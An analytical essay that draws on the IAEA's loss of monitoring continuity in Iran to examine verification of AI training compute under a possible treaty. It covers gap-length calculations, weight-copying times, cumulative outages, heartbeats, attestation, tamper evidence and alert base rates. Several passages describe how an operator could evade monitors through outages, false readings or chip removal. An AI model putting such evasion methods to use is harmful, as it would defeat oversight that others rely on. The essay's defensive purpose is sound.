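The decline began more than four years before the air strikes of June 2025. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the agreement on February 23, 2021. These included the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and places. Iran also stopped providing early design information on new nuclear facilities. From that month, inspectors had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

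The IAEA had trouble reaching its cameras and other instruments in Iran, though they did not all disappear at once. In September 2021 its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the governing board that Iran had failed to respond to requests for access to monitoring equipment. In remarks quoted by Crisis Group, he said the agency's confidence that it could maintain continuity had been declining and had recently declined much further. By November he was warning that a temporary arrangement made in February became harder to rely on each time the two sides extended it. According to Crisis Group, he also said that Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to a workshop at Karaj was seriously affecting their ability to restore continuity there.

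By May 2025, the IAEA had acknowledged that it no longer had continuity of knowledge of the state of Iran's programme, according to Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025). Inspectors knew little about centrifuge production but a great deal about enriched uranium, because they could still measure it.

The agency estimates that on June 13, 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, a short technical step from 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of the 60% material, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's own information and the plants' past operation. *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (Liechtenstein, 2025) reports that Grossi told the Associated Press the 60% material could be enough for as many as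 ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. He added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because of years of poor cooperation over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the visit never took place.

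### From the strikes to the second war

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities until June 24, and the United States bombed three of them on June 22. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On July 2, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The gap in monitoring began because of a foreign attack and continued because Iran refused access, but the same data were missing in both periods.

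The facilities hit included seven that had contained declared nuclear material. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, and on July 30 it reminded Iran that verification was already overdue. It also asked for a special report on the condition of the damaged sites and the uranium in them, which Iran's safeguards agreement requires after an event of this kind.

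Inspectors gradually regained access to sites that had not been bombed. In late August they returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which Russia insisted should remain open to them. On September 9, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran promised to report on the damaged sites "at the earliest possible time".

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had meanwhile started a procedure under the 2015 agreement to restore earlier United Nations sanctions. Their stated grounds included the unexplained uranium and the lack of full cooperation with inspectors. The sanctions returned on September 28, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025), and Iran said it would suspend the Cairo agreement. It still admitted inspectors to some undamaged sites. But on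 November 20, when the board passed another resolution demanding information, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

Sanctions may have kept the IAEA from regaining access. Iran had not produced the promised report in the nineteen days before the sanctions returned, but that is too short a time to tell whether it intended to.

In its report of November 12, the IAEA said it had lost continuity of knowledge of the nuclear material at the affected sites. It didn't accuse Iran of moving any of it. In January 2026 it wrote to Iran that, without reports and access, it would not be able to conclude that no material had been diverted.

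Iran replied by letter on February 2 that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of acts of aggression and continuing threats, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Iran wrote that removing the threats would create the conditions for more cooperation. Grossi answered the next day that cooperation under the agreement could not depend on this.

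The inspectors turned to commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles regularly moving near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. They could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying or why they were there. The agency asked on February 6 to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied the same day that the tunnels had been the target of illegal attacks. By late February, Iran had not let inspectors into any of the damaged facilities since the strikes. It had let them into every undamaged facility at least once, except an unfinished power plant that held no nuclear material.

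### The second war and the position now

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, two days after Grossi attended a round of American-Iranian talks in Geneva. The IAEA stopped inspections for a second time. It followed the damage by satellite, and on March 29 it observed that an attack, which Iran had reported as taking place on March 27, had severely damaged a heavy water plant at Khondab. Planet Labs was by then delaying its images of Iran by 14 days, so the agency presumably had another supplier or a special arrangement.

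Inspectors returned to Bushehr from June 1 to 3 but went nowhere else. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says the agency cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency's board responded on June 10 with a resolution demanding complete information and access. It passed 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions.

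On June 17, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad on ending the war. It provided for diluting the enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the agency then expected to resume inspections. But new strikes between the two countries followed in July, and Iran repeated that it would not admit inspectors to its nuclear facilities, according to The New Arab's *Iran refuses to allow IAEA access to nuclear facilities* (2026).

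On July 10, Rosemary DiCarlo, the United Nations under-secretary-general for political affairs, told the Security Council that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge at all of Iran's declared nuclear facilities since the February attacks (DiCarlo, 2026, *USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*). The agency had also lost track of how much uranium ore concentrate and heavy water Iran was making and holding, and of how many centrifuges and main centrifuge parts. It judged that it would be unable to recover what it had lost.

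The IAEA board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but delayed reporting it to the Security Council to give it time to change course. On September 9, 2026, the board voted to report Iran, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. It was the first such report in 20 years, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). China, Russia and Niger voted against the resolution. China and Russia can also veto new sanctions in the Security Council, so The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) considered further punishment unlikely. Iran rejected the resolution's legal basis.

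Iran's explanation has been fairly consistent. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, argued in June that continuity was lost only after the United States and Israel attacked safeguarded facilities. According to Dawn, he said the IAEA could not ignore the attackers' responsibility and then expect Iran to bear the consequences. Iran has also cited safety at the destroyed sites, continuing hostilities and the lack of an agreement with Washington on the terms of access. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from a Washington institute that favours strong pressure on Iran, notes that the IAEA has rejected these arguments as legally invalid.

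Gharibabadi was right about the uranium, which inspectors were still measuring until the bombing, but wrong about the centrifuges, because Iran had closed the centrifuge workshops to inspectors in 2021. The security argument is harder to dismiss than the IAEA's legal answer suggests. A report that located the surviving uranium could help inspectors, but it could also help an air force choose its next targets. The agency has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account, but it can't promise that nobody will bomb a site after its inspectors leave.

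The deadlock has continued. In a confidential report of November 13, the agency said it still did not know the exact location of the Isfahan enrichment plant or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and told the board that no technical obstacle now kept inspectors out (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The agency had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter. For more than seventeen months, inspectors have not verified uranium that they should verify every month.

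The lack of inspectors also affects negotiations. Chatham House pointed out in 2025 that governments dealing with Iran would have to rely on their own intelligence estimates, so they would have no agreed facts to start from.

### What can still be measured after a gap

The IAEA could recover much of what it has lost on the enriched uranium. If Iran opened the tunnels tomorrow, inspectors could weigh the material and measure its enrichment without needing any recordings from the past seventeen months. Their accounting might be incomplete, because nobody outside Iran knows how much of the uranium survived the strikes. If 20 kilograms were missing, Iran could have hidden them, or they could be under the rubble. But most of the uncertainty would be resolved, because uranium is a stock, and whatever remains can still be measured after a gap in monitoring.

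The IAEA has less evidence for verifying an activity such as centrifuge production. Inspectors could count every machine that Iran showed them, but without production records they trusted, they could not tell how many others Iran had made since February 2021. The specialists whose discussion Blair and Rowe summarised had recognised in 2014 that a verifier who loses information about operations sometimes cannot adequately replace it.

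Even so, past nuclear work often leaves physical traces. Inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cloths, and laboratories can identify single particles of uranium a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The dispute that led to the board's finding against Iran began when inspectors found such particles at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect the particles came from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003.

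Computing leaves nothing comparable. After a gap in monitoring, a verifier can count the AI chips and confirm that none is missing, but a chip used during the gap to train a prohibited model looks the same as one that was idle. The model may survive as a file, which the operator can copy, encrypt or send elsewhere. If no instrument recorded the work as it happened, and no electricity supplier or employee has evidence of it, the verifier has nothing to measure.

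This changes how the sampling rule works. An inspector who visits a fuel store every six months can discover that fuel disappeared in the second month, because it is still missing in the sixth. On the same schedule at a data center, with no recorder running between visits, the inspector learns only what the chips are doing that day. Verifying computing therefore requires instruments that record all the time. Inspectors can then visit less often, provided they can confirm that the recorders worked and nobody altered the data.

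The closest nuclear parallel may be a deep repository for spent fuel. Bean and colleagues explain that inspectors measure the fuel before it goes underground. Once the operator has filled in the tunnels, inspectors can neither measure the fuel again nor reach the seals on its containers, so they watch the entrance and use seismic instruments to detect digging. If those measures fail, somebody could in principle still excavate the fuel and count it, at enormous expense, but an unrecorded hour of computing cannot be recovered at all. The specialists in 2014 recommended that operations whose history a verifier cannot reconstruct have several independent monitoring systems, so that no single failure could disable them all.

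## How much can happen during a monitoring gap

After a monitoring gap, a verifier can calculate the most computing the chips could have done, even though it cannot measure what they actually did. This upper limit shows whether the gap was long enough to hide a prohibited training run. The calculation is simple, but the result depends heavily on its inputs.

### The most computing a gap can hide

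The formula is

*C* = *N* × *P* × *U* × *t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *P* is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, *U* is the share of that speed the work achieves, and *t* is the length of the gap in seconds. Developers can use the same multiplication to estimate how much computing went into a model they have trained. The European Commission (2025) includes a hardware-based approach of this kind in its guidelines on general-purpose AI.

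An H100 can perform up to about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Training usually achieves between 20% and 60% of that peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40%, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. They would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 7 hours, 10²⁵ in about 3 days, and 10²⁶ in about 29 days.

In September 2024 the largest cluster in the world had 100,000 H100s. The largest is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which according to Epoch AI has the computing capacity of 1,475,000 H100s.

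Several laws impose duties once a model's training compute passes a threshold. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, applies to models trained with "greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The EU treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, images or video, and it presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Neither law forbids training above these levels.

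A ban would probably need lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable AI. The treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and, for models that existed before it, further training above 10²³ FLOP. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. By comparison, training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

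The table shows how long three sites would need to reach each of these amounts at 40% of peak speed.

| Training computing | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (draft treaty: approval needed) | 7 hours | 4 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 10²³ FLOP (draft treaty: limit for older models; EU: general-purpose model) | 3 days | 42 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (draft treaty: limit for new models) | 29 days | 7 hours | 28 minutes |
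| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU: presumed systemic risk) | 9.5 months | 3 days | 5 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California: frontier model) | 8 years | 29 days | 2 days |

A 28-minute outage at Colossus 2 could therefore hide an entire run that the draft treaty prohibits. At a site with 1,000 chips, the same outage could hide less than a tenth of the amount of compute that needs approval.

These times are uncertain. Epoch AI's estimates of Colossus 2's power capacity range from 946 megawatts, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, to 1,246 megawatts. At the lower figure, the site would need about two and a half days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, if its computing capacity is lower in proportion. Epoch AI also points out that a data center may run many jobs at once, so one training run might not use the whole site. But a verifier calculating an upper limit has to assume that it did, unless energy records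 or other evidence show otherwise.

A cheating operator might also run chips faster than the table assumes. Scher and colleagues assume 50% of peak speed in an 8-bit format, in which chips work about twice as fast. They calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, compared with 18 days under the table's assumptions. To set a cautious limit, a verifier should therefore divide every time in the table by about two and a half.

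The times for the largest site will also keep getting shorter. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, an outage at the world's largest data center can hide 3.3 times as much computing as an outage of the same length a year earlier.

The site with 10,000 H100s whose network tap stopped for ten hours could have used at most 100,000 chip-hours in that time, or about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is too little to train a new model above the draft treaty's limit, but enough to break the rule on further training of an older one.

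### Training, removing chips and copying models

A prover could also use a gap to remove chips or copy a model it had already trained. How long either takes depends little on how fast the site can train models.

The draft treaty would require owners to keep any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit into two ordinary AI servers. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and governments would update their chip registers at least every 90 days.

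A crew that could remove one eight-chip server every ten minutes would need about 21 hours to take 1,000 chips, so an outage of a few minutes would help it little. Inspectors can also discover the loss afterwards by counting the chips.

However, chips removed during a gap can go on being used undetected until inspectors recount. A thousand H100s in a hidden building could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, and three times that if nobody noticed they were missing until the next 90-day update. The chips would draw only about a megawatt, too little for satellite images to reveal the building reliably. After a gap long enough for someone to remove 1,000 chips, inspectors therefore have less than a month to complete a new count before the chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, even if the cameras are working again.

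An evader could divide the missing chips among many small sites and train one model across them over the internet, a scenario that MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers. In response, MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount on 16 H100s, to the draft treaty's definition of a cluster that owners must register. MIRI estimates that the limit would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. Such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, and MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could keep them all secret. A smaller theft would be easier to hide but would support less training.

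Copying a model is much faster. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored as ordinary computer files. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second would transfer them in just over 13 minutes. The transfer time does not depend on the size of the site or on whether the chips were busy during the outage.

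If a state copies model weights during a monitoring gap, restoring the monitor does not undo the copying. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett notes that it can then run on a few. He also describes verifiable deletion of model weights as an unsolved problem, so a state could delete every copy it had and still be unable to prove this to a rival.

No single maximum gap could cover all of these risks. A 13-minute limit would make many ordinary restarts and power cuts look like possible breaches. A seven-hour limit might be reasonable for training at a site with 100,000 chips, but an operator could transfer a model thirty times in that period. A 29-day limit would match the time 1,000 stolen chips would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but the site they came from could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time.

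It makes more sense to set a separate outage limit for each kind of instrument. The limit for a network tap that guards against copying should be a few minutes. The limit for instruments that track chip use should depend on the size of the site. Cameras and seals that protect the chips themselves could be out of action for longer, provided that inspectors count the chips soon afterwards. The grace period, which is how long the operator may keep computing during an outage, is a separate decision.

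### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

To decide how soon its inspectors should be able to notice missing nuclear material, the IAEA starts with the significant quantity. Its glossary defines this as the amount at which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded." The amount is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which allows for material lost during manufacture.

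The agency then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes the state already has the necessary plants and has tested its methods with substitute materials. It does not count the time to transport the material or assemble the bomb. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal would take 7 to 10 days, and pure compounds of either would take 1 to 3 weeks. Low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment, would take 3 to 12 months.

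A timeliness goal, based on these estimates, sets how often the agency must check to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity all at once. The goal for Iran's highly enriched uranium is one month, but converting pure compounds into metal parts takes one to three weeks, so a state could in principle have the parts ready before inspectors noticed the loss.

Specialists have disagreed about these figures for decades. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, described a wide range of views on how to define timeliness and how much of it inspectors need. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier argument that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller. The IAEA has also missed its own timeliness goals,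 which it fully met in 2000 at 85% of the facilities that held these materials, according to FDD (2017).

### A timeliness goal for computing

The computing equivalent of a significant quantity would be the smallest amount of hidden training that might produce a model the agreement is meant to prevent. For new models, that amount could be the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because, they concede, nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. The IAEA's definition of a significant quantity uses the phrase "cannot be excluded" out of similar caution.

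If *Q* is this amount, the equivalent of conversion time is the time a site would need to reach it:

*T* = *Q* / (*N* × *P* × *U*)

Conversion time for uranium depends on its chemical form and enrichment, so the IAEA can use one table of conversion times worldwide. *T* depends on the size of the site, so the verifier would have to calculate it for each data center and revise it whenever the owner added chips.

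Bean and colleagues' rule is to check at least twice in the time a diversion would take. Under that rule, the timeliness goal would be about two weeks for 1,000 H100s, three and a half hours for 100,000, and 14 minutes for Colossus 2. If a monitor failed, the verifier would have that long to restore it or find out by other means what the chips were doing.

The draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any monitored cluster within 12 hours of an international airport. If the goal is 12 hours, *T* would be 24 hours, which corresponds to about 29,000 H100s. At larger sites, a visiting team would arrive too late, so the verifier would need backup instruments or inspectors already on site. The draft provides for ongoing physical access, at least at first.

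Inspectors could also have a timeliness goal for detecting missing chips, based on how much training the chips could do before anyone noticed. Such a goal is harder to apply to copying a model, since timely detection is useful only if somebody can intervene before the harm is complete. An inspector can look for a missing server, but can't undo the copying after learning that a model left the building yesterday.

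### Work done before the gap

The formula for *T* assumes that the operator starts from nothing, but it may already have a partly trained model. In that case, the verifier should subtract the earlier training, *C*₀:

*T* = (*Q* − *C*₀) / (*N* × *P* × *U*)

Suppose an operator has permission for a training run that ends at 98% of the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. It is allowed to keep the model, and it waits for a monitoring outage. If it then resumed training on 100,000 H100s, it would reach the limit in about 8 minutes.

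An operator can also get a head start without a monitored run, by downloading a public model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and anyone could download many of them. The draft treaty sets its lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training because stopping people from using models that were already public seemed infeasible. The verifier should use 10²³ FLOP as *Q* unless it can rule out that the operator has such a model. This reduces the time available at a site with 100,000 chips from 7 hours to 42 minutes.

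European guidelines are much more permissive about changes to existing models, although they serve a different purpose. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s about 23 hours. A verifier using this rule would accept a gap more than thirty times as long as a verifier following the draft treaty would.

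### Better algorithms shorten the time

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level of AI capability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Scher and colleagues use the lower figure as the historical trend.

If 10²⁴ FLOP is the right limit today, the equivalent a year from now would be 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP at the slow rate and 1.7 × 10²² FLOP at the fast one. 100,000 H100s, which take 7 hours to reach today's limit, would reach the new one in 2 hours 20 minutes at the slow rate or 7 minutes at the fast one. After two years, they would reach the equivalent limit in 46 minutes or 7 seconds. No verifier could plan for both, and a gap limit written into a treaty with no procedure for revising it could be useless within a year.

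Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That is nearly two years' progress at the slow rate, and a similar discovery might come with little warning. Their draft would let the head of the treaty's technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California's law provides for annual updates to its definitions. Annual updates would be far too slow if the highest estimate were right.

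The draft treaty would restrict AI research partly to slow this trend. Barnett warns that such restrictions may be hard to enforce and verify, particularly if AI systems can do the research themselves. A cautious verifier would shorten its gap limits at least every few months.

### Short gaps add up

The IAEA plans for both abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity of nuclear material at once, and protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that eventually add up to that much. Limiting the length of each monitoring gap protects only against abrupt diversion.

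An operator can stop a training run, save the partly trained model and continue weeks later. Developers of large models routinely save and resume runs, because at 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every half hour. If the monitors at such a site failed for six hours every month, the operator could hide 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP during each outage, just under the draft treaty's limit for new models. The hidden total could exceed that limit after two outages and 10²⁵ FLOP after a year.

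Short outages can add up to a large amount of unmonitored computation. A monitor that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year, long enough for a site with 100,000 H100s to perform 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To keep the annual total below 10²⁴ FLOP, the monitor would have to work 99.92% of the time at that site and 99.995% of the time at Colossus 2, which allows 28 minutes of failure a year.

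These figures assume that the operator can switch to the hidden run as soon as monitoring fails and switch back just before monitoring returns. With accidental faults, the operator would often lose time at the start and end of each outage, so many short outages are less useful for cheating than one long outage of the same total length. An operator that causes the outages or knows the maintenance schedule would lose much less time.

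The verifier should therefore limit each gap and also keep a running total, in FLOP, of the computation that could have happened during gaps. The total should cover all of a prover's sites, since ten data centers with 10,000 chips each can do as much hidden computation in an hour as one with 100,000. It should not reset at the end of the year, because the operator may still have a partly trained model from an earlier gap.

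## Detecting disruption and telling an attack from a fault

A verifier can only count the monitoring gaps it notices. If somebody cuts a cable, the data stop and an alarm can follow within a minute, but if somebody moves a sensor to the wrong cable, plausible readings may keep arriving for months. Even after noticing a problem, the verifier may not be able to tell sabotage from an ordinary fault such as a worn-out power supply.

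### Noticing that a monitor has stopped

The simplest safeguard is a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence shows that a monitor or its link has failed. An attacker could record a plain "still working" message and replay it, so the verifier sends the monitor a new random number each time. The monitor signs that number and its latest reading with a secret key stored inside it, so a replayed reply fails the check because it contains an old number. A correct reply shows that a device with the right key is running and can reach the verifier, but not that its sensor is measuring the right thing.

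The verifier has to decide how many missing heartbeats to tolerate before raising an alarm. Suppose 2,000 monitors each send a heartbeat every ten seconds, and the network loses 1% of them at random. An alarm for every missing heartbeat would produce about 173,000 false alarms a day. If the verifier waited for five in a row to go missing from the same monitor, false alarms would occur about once every 19 months, and it would still notice a real outage within a minute. That is well under the 13 minutes it takes to copy a large model over a fast connection. But real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the verifier would need to measure losses on its own links before choosing a threshold.

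A network tap can provide a heartbeat without being queried. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the tap sends the verifier a steady stream of hashes, and an optical splitter gives the prover an identical copy. Both parties record when each hash arrives. If the verifier's stream stops but the prover's continues, the break must be between the splitter and the verifier. If both stop together, the likely cause is the tap or its power supply. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes taps that sign their hashes, which would let the verifier check any copy the prover handed over later.

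Some proposed sensors have no heartbeat signal. Cankaya wants the verifier to install sensors that listen for unexpected radio or sound signals from the servers and send the verifier nothing except an alarm. This protects the prover's secrets, but the verifier can't tell a failed sensor from one that has detected nothing. Both sides would inspect the sensors occasionally, but a heartbeat in a fixed format would reveal a failure much sooner and could carry almost no secret information.

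Heartbeats reveal a total loss of data. If every instrument has its own, they also reveal partial loss and show which instruments are missing.

### Checking that a monitor is genuine and untouched

After an outage, the verifier needs to know whether the device now sending data is the one that stopped, and whether it is running the same software. Attestation can help with both. Aarne (2025) writes in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that processors and network chips in data centers can already prove that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. Ansari explains that on the H100, the proof depends on keys that Nvidia builds into the chip during manufacture. The verifier can compare the software named in the chip's signed report with the approved version.

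Attestation can therefore expose false data caused by altered software or a counterfeit device, but not false data from a genuine device attached to the wrong cable. Attestation also depends on the key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's key could make another device pose as that chip, and they think existing AI chips are probably not secure enough to stop the most capable states from doing this.

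The time a device takes to reply gives a rough check on its location. No signal travels faster than light, so a device that answers within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen reference servers for locating chips would cost less than $1 million over several years. Such a network could detect that a device had moved abroad, but not that it had moved to the next room.

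Seals and tamper-evident housings reveal physical interference. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors routinely examine a random sample of housings. Inspecting 300 out of 2,000 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one opened housing if 20 had been opened, but only a 15% chance if one had. Sampling works well for detecting widespread tampering, but a tap on the only connection out of a large site needs an inspection every time.

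When an inspector finds a broken seal, the verifier has to treat every reading since the last good inspection as possibly false. An electronic seal that logs the time of each opening, or a camera pointed at the equipment, can shorten that period. Cameras show who approached a tap and when, but they may not show what that person did to it. Each camera needs its own heartbeat and should be in view of another camera.

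Aarne proposes combining attestation, tamper-evident cameras and logged access controls in one system that outsiders could check. Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring everyone who enters the building, the devices they handle, the taps' cables and the perimeter. He considers this necessary for the foreseeable future because no known seal or housing can reliably expose tampering by a highly capable state.

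A refusal of access needs no special detection because the inspector knows about it immediately. But it prevents the verifier from examining seals and collecting recordings that it has to check on site. During a long refusal, some of the verifier's methods for finding false data stop working, even if every heartbeat arrives.

### Why false data is harder to notice than silence

The verifier can notice missing readings because they were due at scheduled times, but false readings can arrive on time with valid signatures. To detect false readings, the verifier has to compare two channels that should agree, where one person could not easily have altered both.

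Electricity use should match the declared computing. Baker and colleagues list several signs of a mismatch: the declared jobs run more slowly than they should, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of power use doesn't fit them. Cankaya also proposes using several simple network taps from different suppliers to compute the same hashes, so that an altered tap's hashes would differ from the rest.

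These comparisons work well only if the verifier knows how much disagreement is normal. Hashes either match or don't, but a power estimate always has some error. If a verifier accepts a 5% discrepancy at a site with 100,000 H100s, the operator could use 5,000 chips for hidden training and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. With a smaller tolerance, the verifier would catch more cheating but also accuse more honest operators. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training, so there is little basis for choosing a tolerance.

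False data is harder to produce than silence. Cankaya points out that a prover that disables a tap leaves a gap in the hashes. To avoid this, the prover would have to make the tap produce plausible hashes, and later supply matching data for any hash the verifier challenged. It would also have to get past every layer of checks at each attempt, although it could practise in secret on copies of the equipment. False data should therefore be less common than silence, but it may go undetected for much longer.

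### Whether evidence of tampering is enough

Hardware is tamper-evident if nobody can undermine it without leaving signs, and tamper-proof if nobody can undermine it at all. Some writers also call a device "tamper-proof" if it reacts to an intrusion, though "tamper-responding" is a clearer term. Scher and Thiergart, for example, describe an enclosure that could make an AI chip destroy itself if somebody tried to extract its key. Whether a chip should disable itself is a question of enforcement.

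Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard, as it is for the IAEA. Verification exists to reveal violations so that governments can respond, and a monitor can do this even if it does not survive an attack. Even a state with a specialised laboratory would have to attack its chips one by one, so inspectors could look for traces by examining a sample, cutting open some chips, or checking the chip register for inconsistencies.

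An openly hostile attacker can keep trying until something works, but Cankaya points out that a covert adversary fails if the verifier catches it even once. The verifier can therefore combine several imperfect checks and does not need a perfect barrier.

However, inspectors have to find the evidence in time to be useful, and they could hardly do so before somebody finished copying a model. They also need access, which the host state may refuse. A weakness added at the factory leaves seals intact, and Cankaya cites research on hidden changes to chips that are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

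Evidence of tampering is therefore probably enough to protect chips and records of their use if inspections are frequent, but not to prevent the theft of a model.

### How likely a single alert is to be an attack

Suppose a verifier has 2,000 monitors and each develops a fault once every 1,000 days on average, so the network has about two faults a day. Suppose also that an attack happens once every five years and raises an alert 95% of the time. Over five years, the verifier would receive about 3,650 alerts from faults and an average of 0.95 from attacks. About one alert in 3,800 would come from an attack.

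When attacks are rare, most of a system's alerts can be false even if it detects 95% of attacks. People tend to overlook this, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) describes it as a particular problem for any system that looks for very rare events. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to computer security in 2000, arguing that intrusion detection software needs a very low false-alarm rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the field still does not clearly understand how low that rate must be.

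Even if every attack raised an alert, the chance that a given alert came from an attack would rise only to about 1 in 3,650. More reliable monitors would help more, but each would have to run for about 10,500 years between faults before an alert was as likely to come from an attack as from a fault.

The result also depends on how often attacks happen. A verifier can measure its fault rate within months, but there is no history of attacks on AI monitors from which to estimate the attack rate. The assumed rate of one attack in five years could be far too low in a crisis. If attacks came once a month, a single alert would have about a 1 in 64 chance of being an attack.

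Further evidence can change the odds quickly. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence in an attack / chance of the evidence in a fault)

Suppose a camera shows someone at a monitor's housing just before an alert. If this happens in 90% of attacks but only 1% of faults, the footage multiplies the odds of an attack by 90 and raises its probability from 1 in 3,800 to about 1 in 44. That is far from proof, but it is a good reason to send an inspector.

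### Alerts on unrelated channels

Two alerts at the same site can be much stronger evidence than one. Suppose the 2,000 monitors consist of a network tap and a power meter at each of 1,000 sites, and that the two instruments share no power supply, software or communications link. Faults in both will sometimes begin within an hour of each other by chance. The expected number of such coincidences per day is

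2 × *N* × *f*² × *w*

where *N* is the number of sites, *f* is each instrument's daily fault rate, and *w* is the time window in days. Here it is 2 × 1,000 × (1/1,000)² × (1/24), or one coincidence in 12,000 days, which is about 33 years.

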